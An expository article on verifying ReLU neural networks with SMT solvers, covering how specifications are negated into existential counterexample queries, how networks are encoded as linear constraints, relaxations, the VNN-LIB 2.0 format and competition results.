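# Verifying neural networks by satisfiability: negated specifications as existential first-order formulas

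## Background: networks, specifications and satisfiability

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input from a given set. It borrows its methods from the older practice of proving programs correct, which Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces to Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small factorial routine always stops with the right answer. One group of methods turns the network and the requirement into a single logical formula. A program called a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true.

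### Feed-forward networks and ReLU

A feed-forward network computes a function from real vectors to real vectors in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function f, so its output is f(Ax + b). The map from x to Ax + b is affine, meaning that each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, with no loops. Verification starts after training has set the weights and biases, so A and b are constants and only the inputs vary. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) takes these constants to be rational numbers, which a computer can store exactly.

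A widely used activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which acts on each entry separately. A ReLU is active when z ≥ 0 and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Both phases give the same output at z = 0, so it doesn't matter which one includes that point. The ReLU is linear within each phase, so fixing the phase of every ReLU in a network makes the network a single affine map from input to output. The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces, and networks that use them need different mathematics.

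The running example in later sections is a network from Bollig's notes with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Its first layer has zero biases and the weight rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second layer adds the three results with weights 1, 1 and −1 and has no ReLU. At the input (0.3, 0.8) the three ReLUs receive −0.5, 0.8 and −0.8, so only the middle one is active and the output is 0.8. In general the network computes max(x1, x2), because the last two terms add up to x2, whatever its sign, and the first term adds x1 − x2 whenever x1 is larger.

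### Pre-conditions and post-conditions

Neural networks are often trained for tasks that nobody can define mathematically, such as recognising a picture of a dog. A verifier therefore rarely has a full definition of the right answer. Instead, it checks a narrower requirement, called a specification, that the network's output satisfies a post-condition for every input that satisfies a pre-condition. An input that satisfies the pre-condition but produces an output that violates the post-condition is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the specification false.

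The best-studied specification is local robustness. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network δ-locally robust at an input c, for a small number δ, if it assigns the same label to c and to every input whose entries each differ from those of c by at most δ. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images, the pre-condition is a list of 784 ranges, one per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, each pixel may change by up to a tenth of the scale. The post-condition is that the original label keeps the highest score. Each such specification covers only the inputs near one image, so checking a hundred images takes a hundred specifications. It also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, since a network can misclassify c and still be robust around it.

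The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory on board, they explored replacing the table with 45 small ReLU networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected.

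Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. The pre-condition of the first describes a distant and much slower intruder: distance at least 55,947.691 feet, own speed at least 1,145 feet per second, intruder's speed at most 60 feet per second. Its post-condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The second specification keeps that pre-condition and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst option. This was false for 35 of the networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A false specification can therefore mean that the network is faulty or that the requirement was too strict, and telling which requires knowledge of aircraft.

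The running example uses two specifications, both with the pre-condition that the input lies in the unit square (0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1).

- **Property A:** N(x1, x2) ≤ 1. This is true.
- **Property B:** N(x1, x2) ≤ 0.9. This is false, since N(1, 0) = 1.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Running a network on many inputs takes little compute, and a single bad output refutes a specification, but good outputs don't prove that it holds on untested inputs. Bollig's notes contain a second network with the same shape as the running example but with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. Unlike the running example, it doesn't compute the maximum of its two inputs. At (−10, −10), none of its ReLUs receives a positive number, so it outputs the final bias, 0.07, instead of −10. A tester who tried only (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) would get 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, and might well conclude that it computes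 the maximum to within 0.25.

More tests would have caught that error, but no finite number of tests is enough in general. Suppose a tester has tried a million points between 0 and 1. Somewhere between two neighbouring points there is a gap, and three ReLUs suffice to build a spike inside it:

(ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)) / w

This function is 0 up to a, rises to 1 at a + w, falls back to 0 at a + 2w and stays there. If a and w are chosen so that the spike fits into the gap, the network outputs 0 on every test and 1 at an untested point. Katz and colleagues make the same objection to the earlier certification practice for collision-avoidance systems, which included 1.5 million simulated encounters but still left out almost every point of a continuous input space.

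Testing on a fine enough grid amounts to a proof if the tester also has a limit on how steeply the output can change. But a hundred values along each of the five ACAS Xu inputs already make ten billion points, and a hundred values for each of 784 pixels make more than 10^1,500. Testing every input a computer can represent is also infeasible, since five 32-bit inputs have about 10^48 possible bit patterns. A practical proof therefore has to deal with whole regions of inputs at once, which requires a language for describing them.

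### Formulas, quantifiers and validity

That language is first-order logic. Its simplest arithmetic formulas compare two quantities, as in x + 3y ≤ 10. The connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒) build larger formulas from these. The quantifier ∀x in front of a formula means that the formula holds for every value of x, and ∃x means that it holds for at least one. The order of different quantifiers matters. Over the real numbers, ∀x ∃y (x < y) is true because every number has a larger one, while ∃y ∀x (x < y) is false because no number is larger than all others.

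A variable is free if no quantifier binds it, and the truth of a formula with free variables depends on their values. Such a formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of values makes it true, and valid if every assignment does. For example, x < 10 is satisfiable but not valid, x < x + 1 is valid, and x < x is unsatisfiable. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

In this notation Property B reads

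∀x1 ∀x2 (0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 ⇒ N(x1, x2) ≤ 0.9)

and every specification of the kind above has the same pattern, with the pre-condition to the left of the arrow and the post-condition to the right. A specification is therefore a claim of validity. SMT solvers decide satisfiability, and negating the specification connects the two.

### Theories and SMT solvers

A theory gives meaning to symbols such as + and <, which logic alone leaves uninterpreted, by fixing what kind of numbers the variables range over and what the operations on them do. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), the reference document for the input language that most SMT solvers share, defines the SMT problem as the question of whether some model of a background theory makes a given formula true. The choice of theory can change the answer. For example, the formula x < y ∧ y < x + 1 is satisfiable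 over the real numbers but unsatisfiable over the integers, because no integer lies strictly between x and x + 1 when x is an integer.

The most important theory for ReLU networks is linear real arithmetic, which has real numbers, addition, multiplication by constants, and comparison, but no product of two variables. Since the weights of a trained network are constants, this theory can express the network's affine maps exactly.

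Real devices run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, but many verifiers reason over the real numbers. This difference can change whether a formula is satisfiable. In exact arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, but in the usual 64-bit format the sum is slightly larger than the stored value of 0.3. The formula 0.1 + 0.2 ≠ 0.3 is therefore unsatisfiable over the reals and satisfiable in floating point. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the common query language for neural network verifiers, in which users must declare a number type for each query. Declaring the type "real" explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding.

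An SMT solver takes in a list of variables with their types and a list of conditions. For the formula above, the input looks like this:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (< x y))
(assert (< y (+ x 1.0)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver's task is to find values that meet all the asserted conditions at once. Here it returns "sat" (satisfiable) and, on a further command, values such as x = 0 and y = 1/2. With integers in place of real numbers it returns "unsat", a stronger answer because it rules out every assignment, and some solvers can add a proof. The third possible answer is "unknown", which, according to Microsoft's online guide to its solver Z3, means that the solver cannot determine whether the formula is satisfiable. According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial page for another solver, cvc5, this can happen when the problem contains quantifiers. Queries about networks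 usually avoid that difficulty because the assertions in VNN-LIB have no quantifiers, and the solver looks for values of the free variables.

Specialised verifiers for neural networks use the same interface, except that the network is supplied in a separate file. Each problem in their annual competition consists of a network, a pre-condition, a post-condition and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest round. The query describes the counterexamples, so "unsat" means that the specification holds and "sat" means that it fails.

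### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it reports every specification as either proved or false. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, and one that always answered "proved" would be complete in this sense.

Many fast verifiers are incomplete by design. They check a relaxation, a looser set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly others. If nothing the relaxation allows violates the post-condition, then nothing the network does violates it either. If something does violate it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never show that behaviour. Albarghouthi also applies the words "sound" and "complete" to the translation of a network into a formula. The translation is sound if the formula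 includes every behaviour of the network, and complete if it adds none. A relaxation is sound and incomplete in this sense too.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer only given enough time, which may be longer than anyone will wait. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout or "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. This scoring gives a fair picture of how the field ranks soundness above completeness. A procedure proved sound can also lose that guarantee when implemented. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete for exact arithmetic, but ran it in floating-point arithmetic because exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. They added checks to keep the rounding error small, but state that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

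## Turning a property of all inputs into a search for one counterexample

Four lines of logic turn the negation of a specification into the claim that one bad input exists. Let P be the pre-condition, Q the post-condition and N the network. The negated specification then simplifies as follows:

1. ¬∀x (P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x)))
2. ∃x ¬(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))), because a formula fails to hold for all x exactly when it fails for at least one x.
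3. ∃x ¬(¬P(x) ∨ Q(N(x))), because "if A then B" abbreviates "not A, or B".
4. ∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬Q(N(x))), because "not (A or B)" means "not A and not B".

Each line is equivalent to the one above it, so the last line is true exactly when the specification is false. Any x that makes the last line true is a counterexample, because it lies in the region and gives a bad output. If no such x exists, the specification holds for every input. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, point out that search-based verifiers such as Reluplex rely on this equivalence.

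For Property B the last line becomes

∃x1 ∃x2 (0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 ∧ N(x1, x2) > 0.9)

and (1, 0) makes it true. For Property A the final comparison is N(x1, x2) > 1, and no point of the unit square satisfies it.

Negating the specification leaves the pre-condition unchanged, negates the post-condition, and replaces the implication with "and", which gives ∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬Q(N(x))). Keeping the implication and negating only the post-condition would give ∃x (P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(N(x))). Every input outside the region satisfies that formula, because an implication with a false left side is true. For Property A, a solver could then return "sat" with the point (5, 5), which lies outside the unit square and so is not a counterexample.

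### Writing the network as constraints

The formula for Property B still contains N, and linear real arithmetic has no symbol for a trained network. The remedy is a new variable for every value that the network computes on the way to its output. In the running example, let z1, z2 and z3 be the numbers that the three ReLUs receive, r1, r2 and r3 their outputs, and y the output of the network:

- z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2, z3 = −x2
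- r1 = ReLU(z1), r2 = ReLU(z2), r3 = ReLU(z3)
- y = r1 + r2 − r3

The first and last lines are already linear. Each ReLU equation becomes a disjunction of two linear cases, one for each phase:

(z ≤ 0 ∧ r = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ r = z)

Bollig does this for any ReLU network, one layer at a time. Each layer's output variables are also the next layer's input variables, and existential quantifiers bind all the variables between the network's input x and its output y. The resulting formula φ(x, y) is true exactly when N(x) = y.

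The formula also stays small, with a length roughly proportional to the number of weights. A layer with m inputs and n ReLUs adds n linear equations, each with at most m weights and a bias, and n disjunctions of four comparisons each. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and biases, so its formula has about 13,000 coefficients and 300 disjunctions.

The new variables keep the formula small. Without them, the expression for each neuron would include a copy of the expression for every neuron in the previous layer. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, so the expression for a single output score would contain 50^6 copies of first-layer neurons, more than 15 billion. Listing every combination of phases as a separate linear case could take up to 2^300 cases. The short formula still describes all these combinations, and a later section covers the computation needed to search through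 them.

Many verifiers store the two kinds of constraint separately. In the 2025 paper *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, a query consists of a list of variables, a matrix of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a list of ReLU constraints. Everything except the ReLU constraints forms a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The running example has only three ReLU constraints.

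### Why the hidden variables cause no alternation

The specification begins with "for all x", while the formula φ contains "there exist" quantifiers for the hidden values. Formulas that mix the two kinds are much harder to decide, so it is worth checking that the mixture really disappears. There are two natural ways to put φ into a specification:

- **All-outputs form:** ∀x ∀y (P(x) ∧ φ(x, y) ⇒ Q(y)). Every output that the constraints allow for x is good.
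- **Some-output form:** ∀x (P(x) ⇒ ∃y (φ(x, y) ∧ Q(y))). At least one output that the constraints allow for x is good.

The negation of the all-outputs form is ∃x ∃y (P(x) ∧ φ(x, y) ∧ ¬Q(y)), which has only existential quantifiers. The negation of the some-output form is ∃x (P(x) ∧ ∀y (φ(x, y) ⇒ ¬Q(y))), which has a universal quantifier inside an existential one. The hidden variables in φ also become universal, because φ is the premise of the implication.

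The two forms are equivalent for a network because it is a total, single-valued function. It gives exactly one output for each input, so "every output" and "some output" refer to the same value. If an input had no output, the all-outputs form would hold vacuously there and the some-output form would fail. If an input had two outputs, one good and one bad, the some-output form would hold and the all-outputs form would fail. Because the forms are equivalent, the specification can always be written in the all-outputs form, whose negation is existential. The equivalence would fail for a network that draws random numbers as it runs, unless those numbers were also treated as inputs.

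In the negated all-outputs form, φ has no negation in front of it, so the existential quantifiers over its hidden variables can move to the front of the whole formula, as long as no hidden variable shares a name with a variable elsewhere. The result is an existential formula, with all its "there exists" quantifiers in front of a quantifier-free formula. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*, also from 2025, calls this the counterexample query and defines a network as safe exactly when the query is unsatisfiable.

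Sometimes a specification seems to alternate when it doesn't. Bollig's notes include the requirement that the order of the inputs should not matter, which for two inputs reads

∀x1 ∀x2 ∃y (N(x1, x2) = y ∧ N(x2, x1) = y)

Its direct negation has "for all y" inside "there exist x1 and x2". But the only y that could work is the output at (x1, x2), so the negation is equivalent to

∃x1 ∃x2 ∃y (N(x1, x2) = y ∧ N(x2, x1) ≠ y)

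This leaves the condition that N(x2, x1) is not y. Simply negating φ(x2, x1, y) would turn the quantifiers for the hidden values into universal ones. Bollig instead uses a fresh output variable y′ and writes

∃y′ (φ(x2, x1, y′) ∧ y′ ≠ y)

In other words, the network has an output at (x2, x1) that differs from y. The inequality abbreviates "y′ < y or y′ > y", and if the network has several outputs, only one of them needs to differ. Each use adds one more copy of the network's formula, so the size remains polynomial. Bollig calls the set of formulas built this way the existential fragment of neural network logic, and proves that every formula in it translates into existential linear real arithmetic when the networks use ReLUs.

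A quantifier over outputs can be exchanged between ∀ and ∃ because the input determines the output. The same exchange fails for inputs, since some numbers may have no matching input and others may have many. The claim that every number is an output of the network, ∀y ∃x N(x) = y, therefore has an alternation of quantifiers that the exchange can't remove. The next section covers properties of this kind.

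The solver doesn't need the existential quantifiers at the front, because a formula with free variables is satisfiable exactly when the same formula with "there exists" in front for each variable is true. Leaving the variables free also lets the user see the counterexample. As Cohen and Stricman explain, a solver returns values only for free variables, so if a quantifier binds x, the user learns whether a counterexample exists but not what it is.

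### The full query for Properties A and B

In the SMT-LIB language, the query for Property A looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real) (declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const z1 Real) (declare-const z2 Real) (declare-const z3 Real)
(declare-const r1 Real) (declare-const r2 Real) (declare-const r3 Real)
(declare-const y Real)

; pre-condition
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
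(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))

; first layer
(assert (= z1 (- x1 x2)))
(assert (= z2 x2))
(assert (= z3 (- x2)))

; ReLUs, one disjunction each
(assert (or (and (<= z1 0.0) (= r1 0.0)) (and (> z1 0.0) (= r1 z1))))
(assert (or (and (<= z2 0.0) (= r2 0.0)) (and (> z2 0.0) (= r2 z2))))
(assert (or (and (<= z3 0.0) (= r3 0.0)) (and (> z3 0.0) (= r3 z3))))

; output layer
(assert (= y (- (+ r1 r2) r3)))

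; negated post-condition
(assert (> y 1.0))
(check-sat)
```

The name QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. For Property B, only the last assertion changes, to `(assert (> y 0.9))`.

The answer for Property A is "unsat", which can be checked by hand. Since x2 is at least 0, r2 equals x2 in either phase, and z3 is at most 0, so r3 must be 0. Therefore y = r1 + x2, and only the first ReLU needs a case split. If it is inactive, y = x2, which is at most 1. If it is active, y = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict y > 1.

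With 0.9 as the threshold, both contradictions disappear. The solver returns "sat", and the command `(get-model)` makes it print values for all nine variables. One possibility is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, z1 = r1 = y = 1 and 0 for the rest. Another has x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.95, because any point of the square with a coordinate above 0.9 works. The counterexample is just the values of x1 and x2. The other seven values record the network's computation on that input, which anyone can check by running the network.

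### What happens when the constraints are looser

The network's constraints appear in the query without negation, joined to the other conditions by "and", so loosening them never removes a solution. Any counterexample to the specification therefore also satisfies the relaxed query. This makes relaxation sound, because "unsat" still proves the specification, but incomplete, because a "sat" answer may come from values that only the relaxation allows.

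In the running example, x1 − x2 is at most 1 on the unit square, so r1 lies between 0 and 1. If we replace the disjunction for the first ReLU with the bounds 0 ≤ r1 ≤ 1, the output is still y = r1 + x2, but it can now be as large as 2. The looser query for the post-condition y ≤ 2 is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves that specification without a case split. But the looser query for Property A is satisfiable, for example with x1 = 0, x2 = 1, r1 = 1 and y = 2. This is a false counterexample, which most papers call spurious, because the real network outputs 1 at (0, 1). Running the network on this input shows that the counterexample is false but leaves Property A undecided.

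The guarantee depends on using the all-outputs form, because the looser constraints can allow several outputs for one input, and the two forms are then no longer equivalent. Property B is false because N(1, 0) = 1, but with 0 ≤ r1 ≤ 1 the constraints also allow y = 0 at that input. The some-output form would accept (1, 0) because of that second output, which the network never produces there. In general, loosening a constraint under a negation makes the query harder to satisfy, so an "unsat" answer no longer proves the property.

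*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to whole networks. It defines one query as an over-approximation of another if the second is "unsat" whenever the first is. Its example is a network with one input and two ReLUs that computes 34x for positive x, and a specification that the output is at most 800 for inputs from 20 to 21. The specification is true, since the largest output is 714, at x = 21. Merging the two ReLUs into one, with the larger input weight and the sum of the output weights, gives a smaller network that computes 70x. The merged network's output is never lower than the original's, which is enough when the negated post-condition has the form y > c. The merged network doesn't have to be a superset of the original behaviour, and here it isn't, because it gives different outputs.

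The merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20, which is over 800 and so appears to be a counterexample, although the original outputs 680 there. Cohen and colleagues tighten the post-condition instead of undoing some of the merging, which is the usual next step. On this range the merged output exceeds the original by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so an original output above 800 would need a merged output above 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 70 · 21 = 1,470, so the tightened query on the smaller network is unsatisfiable, and the original network meets the specification.

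A search with added constraints, such as one that fixes some ReLUs in one phase or covers only a corner of the input region, can find real counterexamples. If it finds none, the specification may still be false.

### Mistakes in the negation

Most errors in practice come from the last part of the query, the negated post-condition. For local robustness, the post-condition is a conjunction that requires the original label's score to exceed each rival's. Its negation is a disjunction with one case for each rival, so a digit classifier with ten labels needs nine cases. Ladner and colleagues state that competition entries must write robustness as a query that any of the other classes can satisfy.

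Writing the negated property as nine separate assertions, one per rival, is an easy mistake to make. A solver joins separate assertions with "and", so these describe an input at which all nine rivals beat the original label. An input that gives the original label a score of 5, one rival 6 and another rival 1 is a real counterexample, but it doesn't satisfy all nine assertions. The solver might then answer "unsat" for a network that isn't robust.

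The negations of some specifications add no case split. The second ACAS Xu specification, for example, requires at least one of the other four scores to be higher than the score for "clear of conflict". This post-condition is a disjunction, so its negation is a conjunction of four comparisons.

A verifier that accepts only conjunctions can handle robustness as nine queries, one for each rival. The specification holds if all nine are "unsat" and fails if any is "sat". Extra neurons can also merge the rivals into one output. Cohen and colleagues assume a single output that the query compares with a constant, and note that this loses no generality. For a label c and two rivals j and k, at least one rival reaches the score of c exactly when max(yj − yc, yk − yc) ≥ 0. The running example is a network that computes the maximum of two numbers, so eight copies of it, with 24 ReLUs in total, are enough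 for nine rivals.

Negation also swaps strict and non-strict inequalities. The negation of "at most 1" is "greater than 1", and the negation of "less than 1" is "at least 1". If the query for Property A ended with `(>= y 1.0)`, the solver could return (1, 0), where the output is exactly 1 and the specification is met. That mistake loosens the query, so it can only produce false counterexamples. The reverse mistake is worse because it can lead the user to take a false specification as proved. For example, N(x1, x2) < 1 is false on the unit square, but a query with `(> y 1.0)` is "unsat".

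For a classifier, the query depends on how the network breaks ties. Bollig's definition assigns the first label among those with the highest score, so an exact query tests whether any label earlier in the list scores at least as high as the original label, or any later label scores strictly higher.

Ladner and colleagues describe the same issue in the annual competition. In earlier rounds, a counterexample counted if it violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. But a tolerance loosens the query, so an "unsat" query can become "sat". One tool could prove a specification while another reported a counterexample, and in principle both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began checking submitted inputs against the original input constraints with no tolerance.

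A different mistake is to write a pre-condition that no input satisfies. The query is then unsatisfiable whatever the network does, and the specification holds trivially. Swapping the two bounds of one variable is enough to cause this, since no x1 satisfies 0.9 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.1. The solver returns the same "unsat" as it would for a real proof. Running the query again without the negated post-condition reveals the mistake. Because a network has an output for every input, the remaining constraints are satisfiable exactly when the pre-condition is. If the pre-condition is satisfiable alone but not together with the network's constraints, the encoding of the network contains an error, and no "unsat" answer based on it can be trusted.

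Some pre-conditions are hard to write as formulas. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network that must slow a car down whenever a stop sign appears in the camera image. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so they train a second network to detect one and use its output in the pre-condition. The query then contains the constraints of both networks, neither of them negated, and requires that the detector's output is "yes" and the driving network's output is not "decelerate". The reduction works as before, but its value depends on the detector. A counterexample may be an image that the detector wrongly takes for a stop sign, and an "unsat" answer doesn't cover the stop signs that the detector misses.

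### From convention to standard: VNN-LIB

An SMT-LIB query contains every weight of the network. Specialised verifiers instead read the network from a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained models, so the query file holds only the conditions on inputs and outputs. *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) proposed VNN-LIB as the format for those conditions, because without a common format researchers could hardly share benchmarks or reproduce each other's results. The competition was already using a preliminary version of VNN-LIB.

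Version 1.0 was a small subset of SMT-LIB. By convention, variables beginning with X stood for inputs and those beginning with Y for outputs. Roy and colleagues give an example that fixes ten inputs at 0 and ends with the line `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))`. The format did not specify whether this line stated the property the user wanted or its violation. The competition settled this by reading all such files as definitions of counterexamples. If a user wrote down the desired property by mistake, the verifier would have searched for inputs that satisfied it instead of inputs that violated it.

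Roy and colleagues list four weaknesses of version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. It had no way to state which kind of numbers the solver should use. It also had no formal semantics (an exact definition of the mathematical problem a file represents), so nobody could prove that a verifier handled the files correctly. To get round the single-network limit, users merged several networks into one ONNX file. But the merged file was not the one that would run in practice, and the verifier could no longer detect that two parts were copies of the same network and reuse results between them.

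In version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues presented in May 2026, Property B looks like this after an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.9))
```

The file doesn't include the weights, and the user tells the solver which ONNX file belongs to the name N.

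The standard now defines what such a file means. A query and its models are satisfiable if some assignment of values to the declared inputs makes all the assertions true together. Because this definition is existential, a solver has to either answer "unsat" or give an input that makes them all true.

In this definition, "there exists" applies only to the inputs. The values of the outputs, and of any hidden layers the user declares, come from running the model on those inputs. There are no hidden variables to quantify because the standard requires every model to represent a mathematical function. Competition practice matches this. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers ignored the output values in submitted counterexamples and recomputed them from the inputs.

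The language has "and", "or", six comparisons and basic arithmetic, but no "not". Leaving out "not" doesn't limit what it can express over the real numbers, because a negation can always be moved inwards until it applies to a single comparison, which can then be replaced by its opposite. But a user or a compiler has to negate the specification before writing the file. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, a 2024 paper, describes a compiler that lets users write specifications with "for all", then negates each one and compiles it as a "there exists". One such specification can produce several queries, and a solution to any of them is a counterexample.

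A query's meaning was hard to define because it depends on the meaning of the network file, and ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues solved this with what they call a network theory. Like an ordinary theory in SMT, it fixes the meaning of numbers and arithmetic symbols, but it must also define what counts as a model, how to refer to the values inside a model, and which function a model computes. The definition of VNN-LIB uses only these items, so each version of ONNX can supply its own network theory without changing the query language. The language could also work with other model formats, such as PyTorch's.

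This arrangement defines a query precisely, but only relative to a definition of the network. Until ONNX has a formal semantics, two tools can interpret the query the same way but an operation in the model differently. A working group has been preparing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues published their paper.

The new version has spread quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 file. The tools could read most of these files, and used the version 1.0 file when the newer one contained something they didn't recognise. According to *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, the accompanying parsers ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers.

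## Properties whose negation is not a purely existential formula

A query can contain several copies of a network's constraints, so the reduction also covers "for all" specifications that involve several inputs or several networks. It fails when a property requires that, for every value of one variable, a suitable input or suitable weights exist.

### Comparing two runs of a network

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. For the running example and its input x1, this reads

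∀x1 ∀x1′ ∀x2 (x1 ≤ x1′ ⇒ N(x1, x2) ≤ N(x1′, x2))

The negation needs the network's formula φ twice, with separate hidden variables:

∃x1 ∃x1′ ∃x2 ∃y ∃y′ (x1 ≤ x1′ ∧ φ(x1, x2, y) ∧ φ(x1′, x2, y′) ∧ y > y′)

This query has six ReLUs and is unsatisfiable. In both copies the second and third ReLUs receive x2 and −x2, so they contribute the same amount to y and y′. The condition y > y′ therefore requires ReLU(x1 − x2) > ReLU(x1′ − x2), which contradicts x1 ≤ x1′.

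That argument compares the copies neuron by neuron, so a verifier that bounds each copy separately would miss it. On the unit square, for example, both outputs range over exactly 0 to 1, which doesn't rule out y > y′. The format of Roy and colleagues therefore lets a user declare one network "equal to" or "isomorphic to" another, as a hint that the solver may be able to share bounds between them.

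Bollig writes several other properties of this kind as formulas. Their counterexamples are:

- **Equivalence of two networks:** an input to which the networks give different labels. If there is none, a small network can safely replace a large one.
- **Independence from a protected attribute:** two loan applicants who differ only in, say, gender or ethnicity and get different decisions.
- **Injectivity:** two different inputs with the same output. The running example isn't injective, since (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) both give 1.
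- **Global robustness:** an input from a given region and a second input, at most a small distance away, with a different label.

Global robustness fails on any connected region that contains two labels, because points on either side of the border between them can be arbitrarily close together. Bollig's example of a region is the set of training images, for which the property amounts to local robustness around each image. A more useful version for a whole region limits how much the scores may change. The running example meets such a limit, because changing each input by at most δ changes the maximum by at most δ.

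Copying a network doubles the length of the formula but squares the number of possible phase combinations, so two copies of an ACAS Xu network have up to 2^600. Two benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition tested queries over two ACAS Xu networks, with 50 instances each and an average of about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: refuted |
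|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 0 | 50 |

The organisers had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, so their report doesn't state the exact properties. Every specification in the monotonic benchmark was false, so it tested only how well the tools find counterexamples. The isomorphic benchmark also required proofs, and only α,β-CROWN solved every instance. PyRAT solved 40 instances and Vibecheck solved 38, although both had solved all 186 instances of the standard ACAS Xu benchmark, which uses one copy of the network. The properties also differ, so the extra copy may not be the only reason they did worse.

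Verifiers can also prove monotonicity. Another benchmark contains networks that estimate the size of a database query's result or choose the bitrate of a video. Some of its specifications require a larger output for a larger input, and the rest limit the prediction error. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances.

### Surjectivity, repair and synthesis

The claim from the previous section that every number is an output of the network is called surjectivity:

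∀y ∃x N(x) = y

Its negation is

∃y ∀x N(x) ≠ y

Negation swaps "for all" and "there exists", so a formula that contains both still contains both after negation. For example, the negation of "every value y is produced by some input" is "there exists a value y that no input produces". A solver could guess y, but to confirm the guess it would have to prove that no input produces y. That proof is itself a verification problem, and there are infinitely many values of y to try.

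Someone who can guess a formula for the input in terms of the output can remove the alternation by hand. In the running example, the input (y, y) always gives the output y, and this claim, ∀y N(y, y) = y, implies surjectivity. Its negation, ∃y N(y, y) ≠ y, is an ordinary query, and it is unsatisfiable. A wrong guess would have made the query satisfiable without showing that the network isn't surjective.

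The quantifier alternation also disappears if there are only finitely many outputs to cover. To check that an ACAS Xu network can give each of its five advisories, a user can run five existential queries, one per advisory. The property holds if all five return "sat", whereas "sat" usually means that the property is violated.

Repair has the quantifiers in the opposite order. The task is to find new weights w for a faulty network so that it meets its specification on every input:

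∃w ∀x (P(x) ⇒ Q(N_w(x)))

The negation states that every choice of weights has a counterexample. Cohen and Strichman study this formula. Synthesis, which means finding a correct network from scratch, leads to a formula of the same form.

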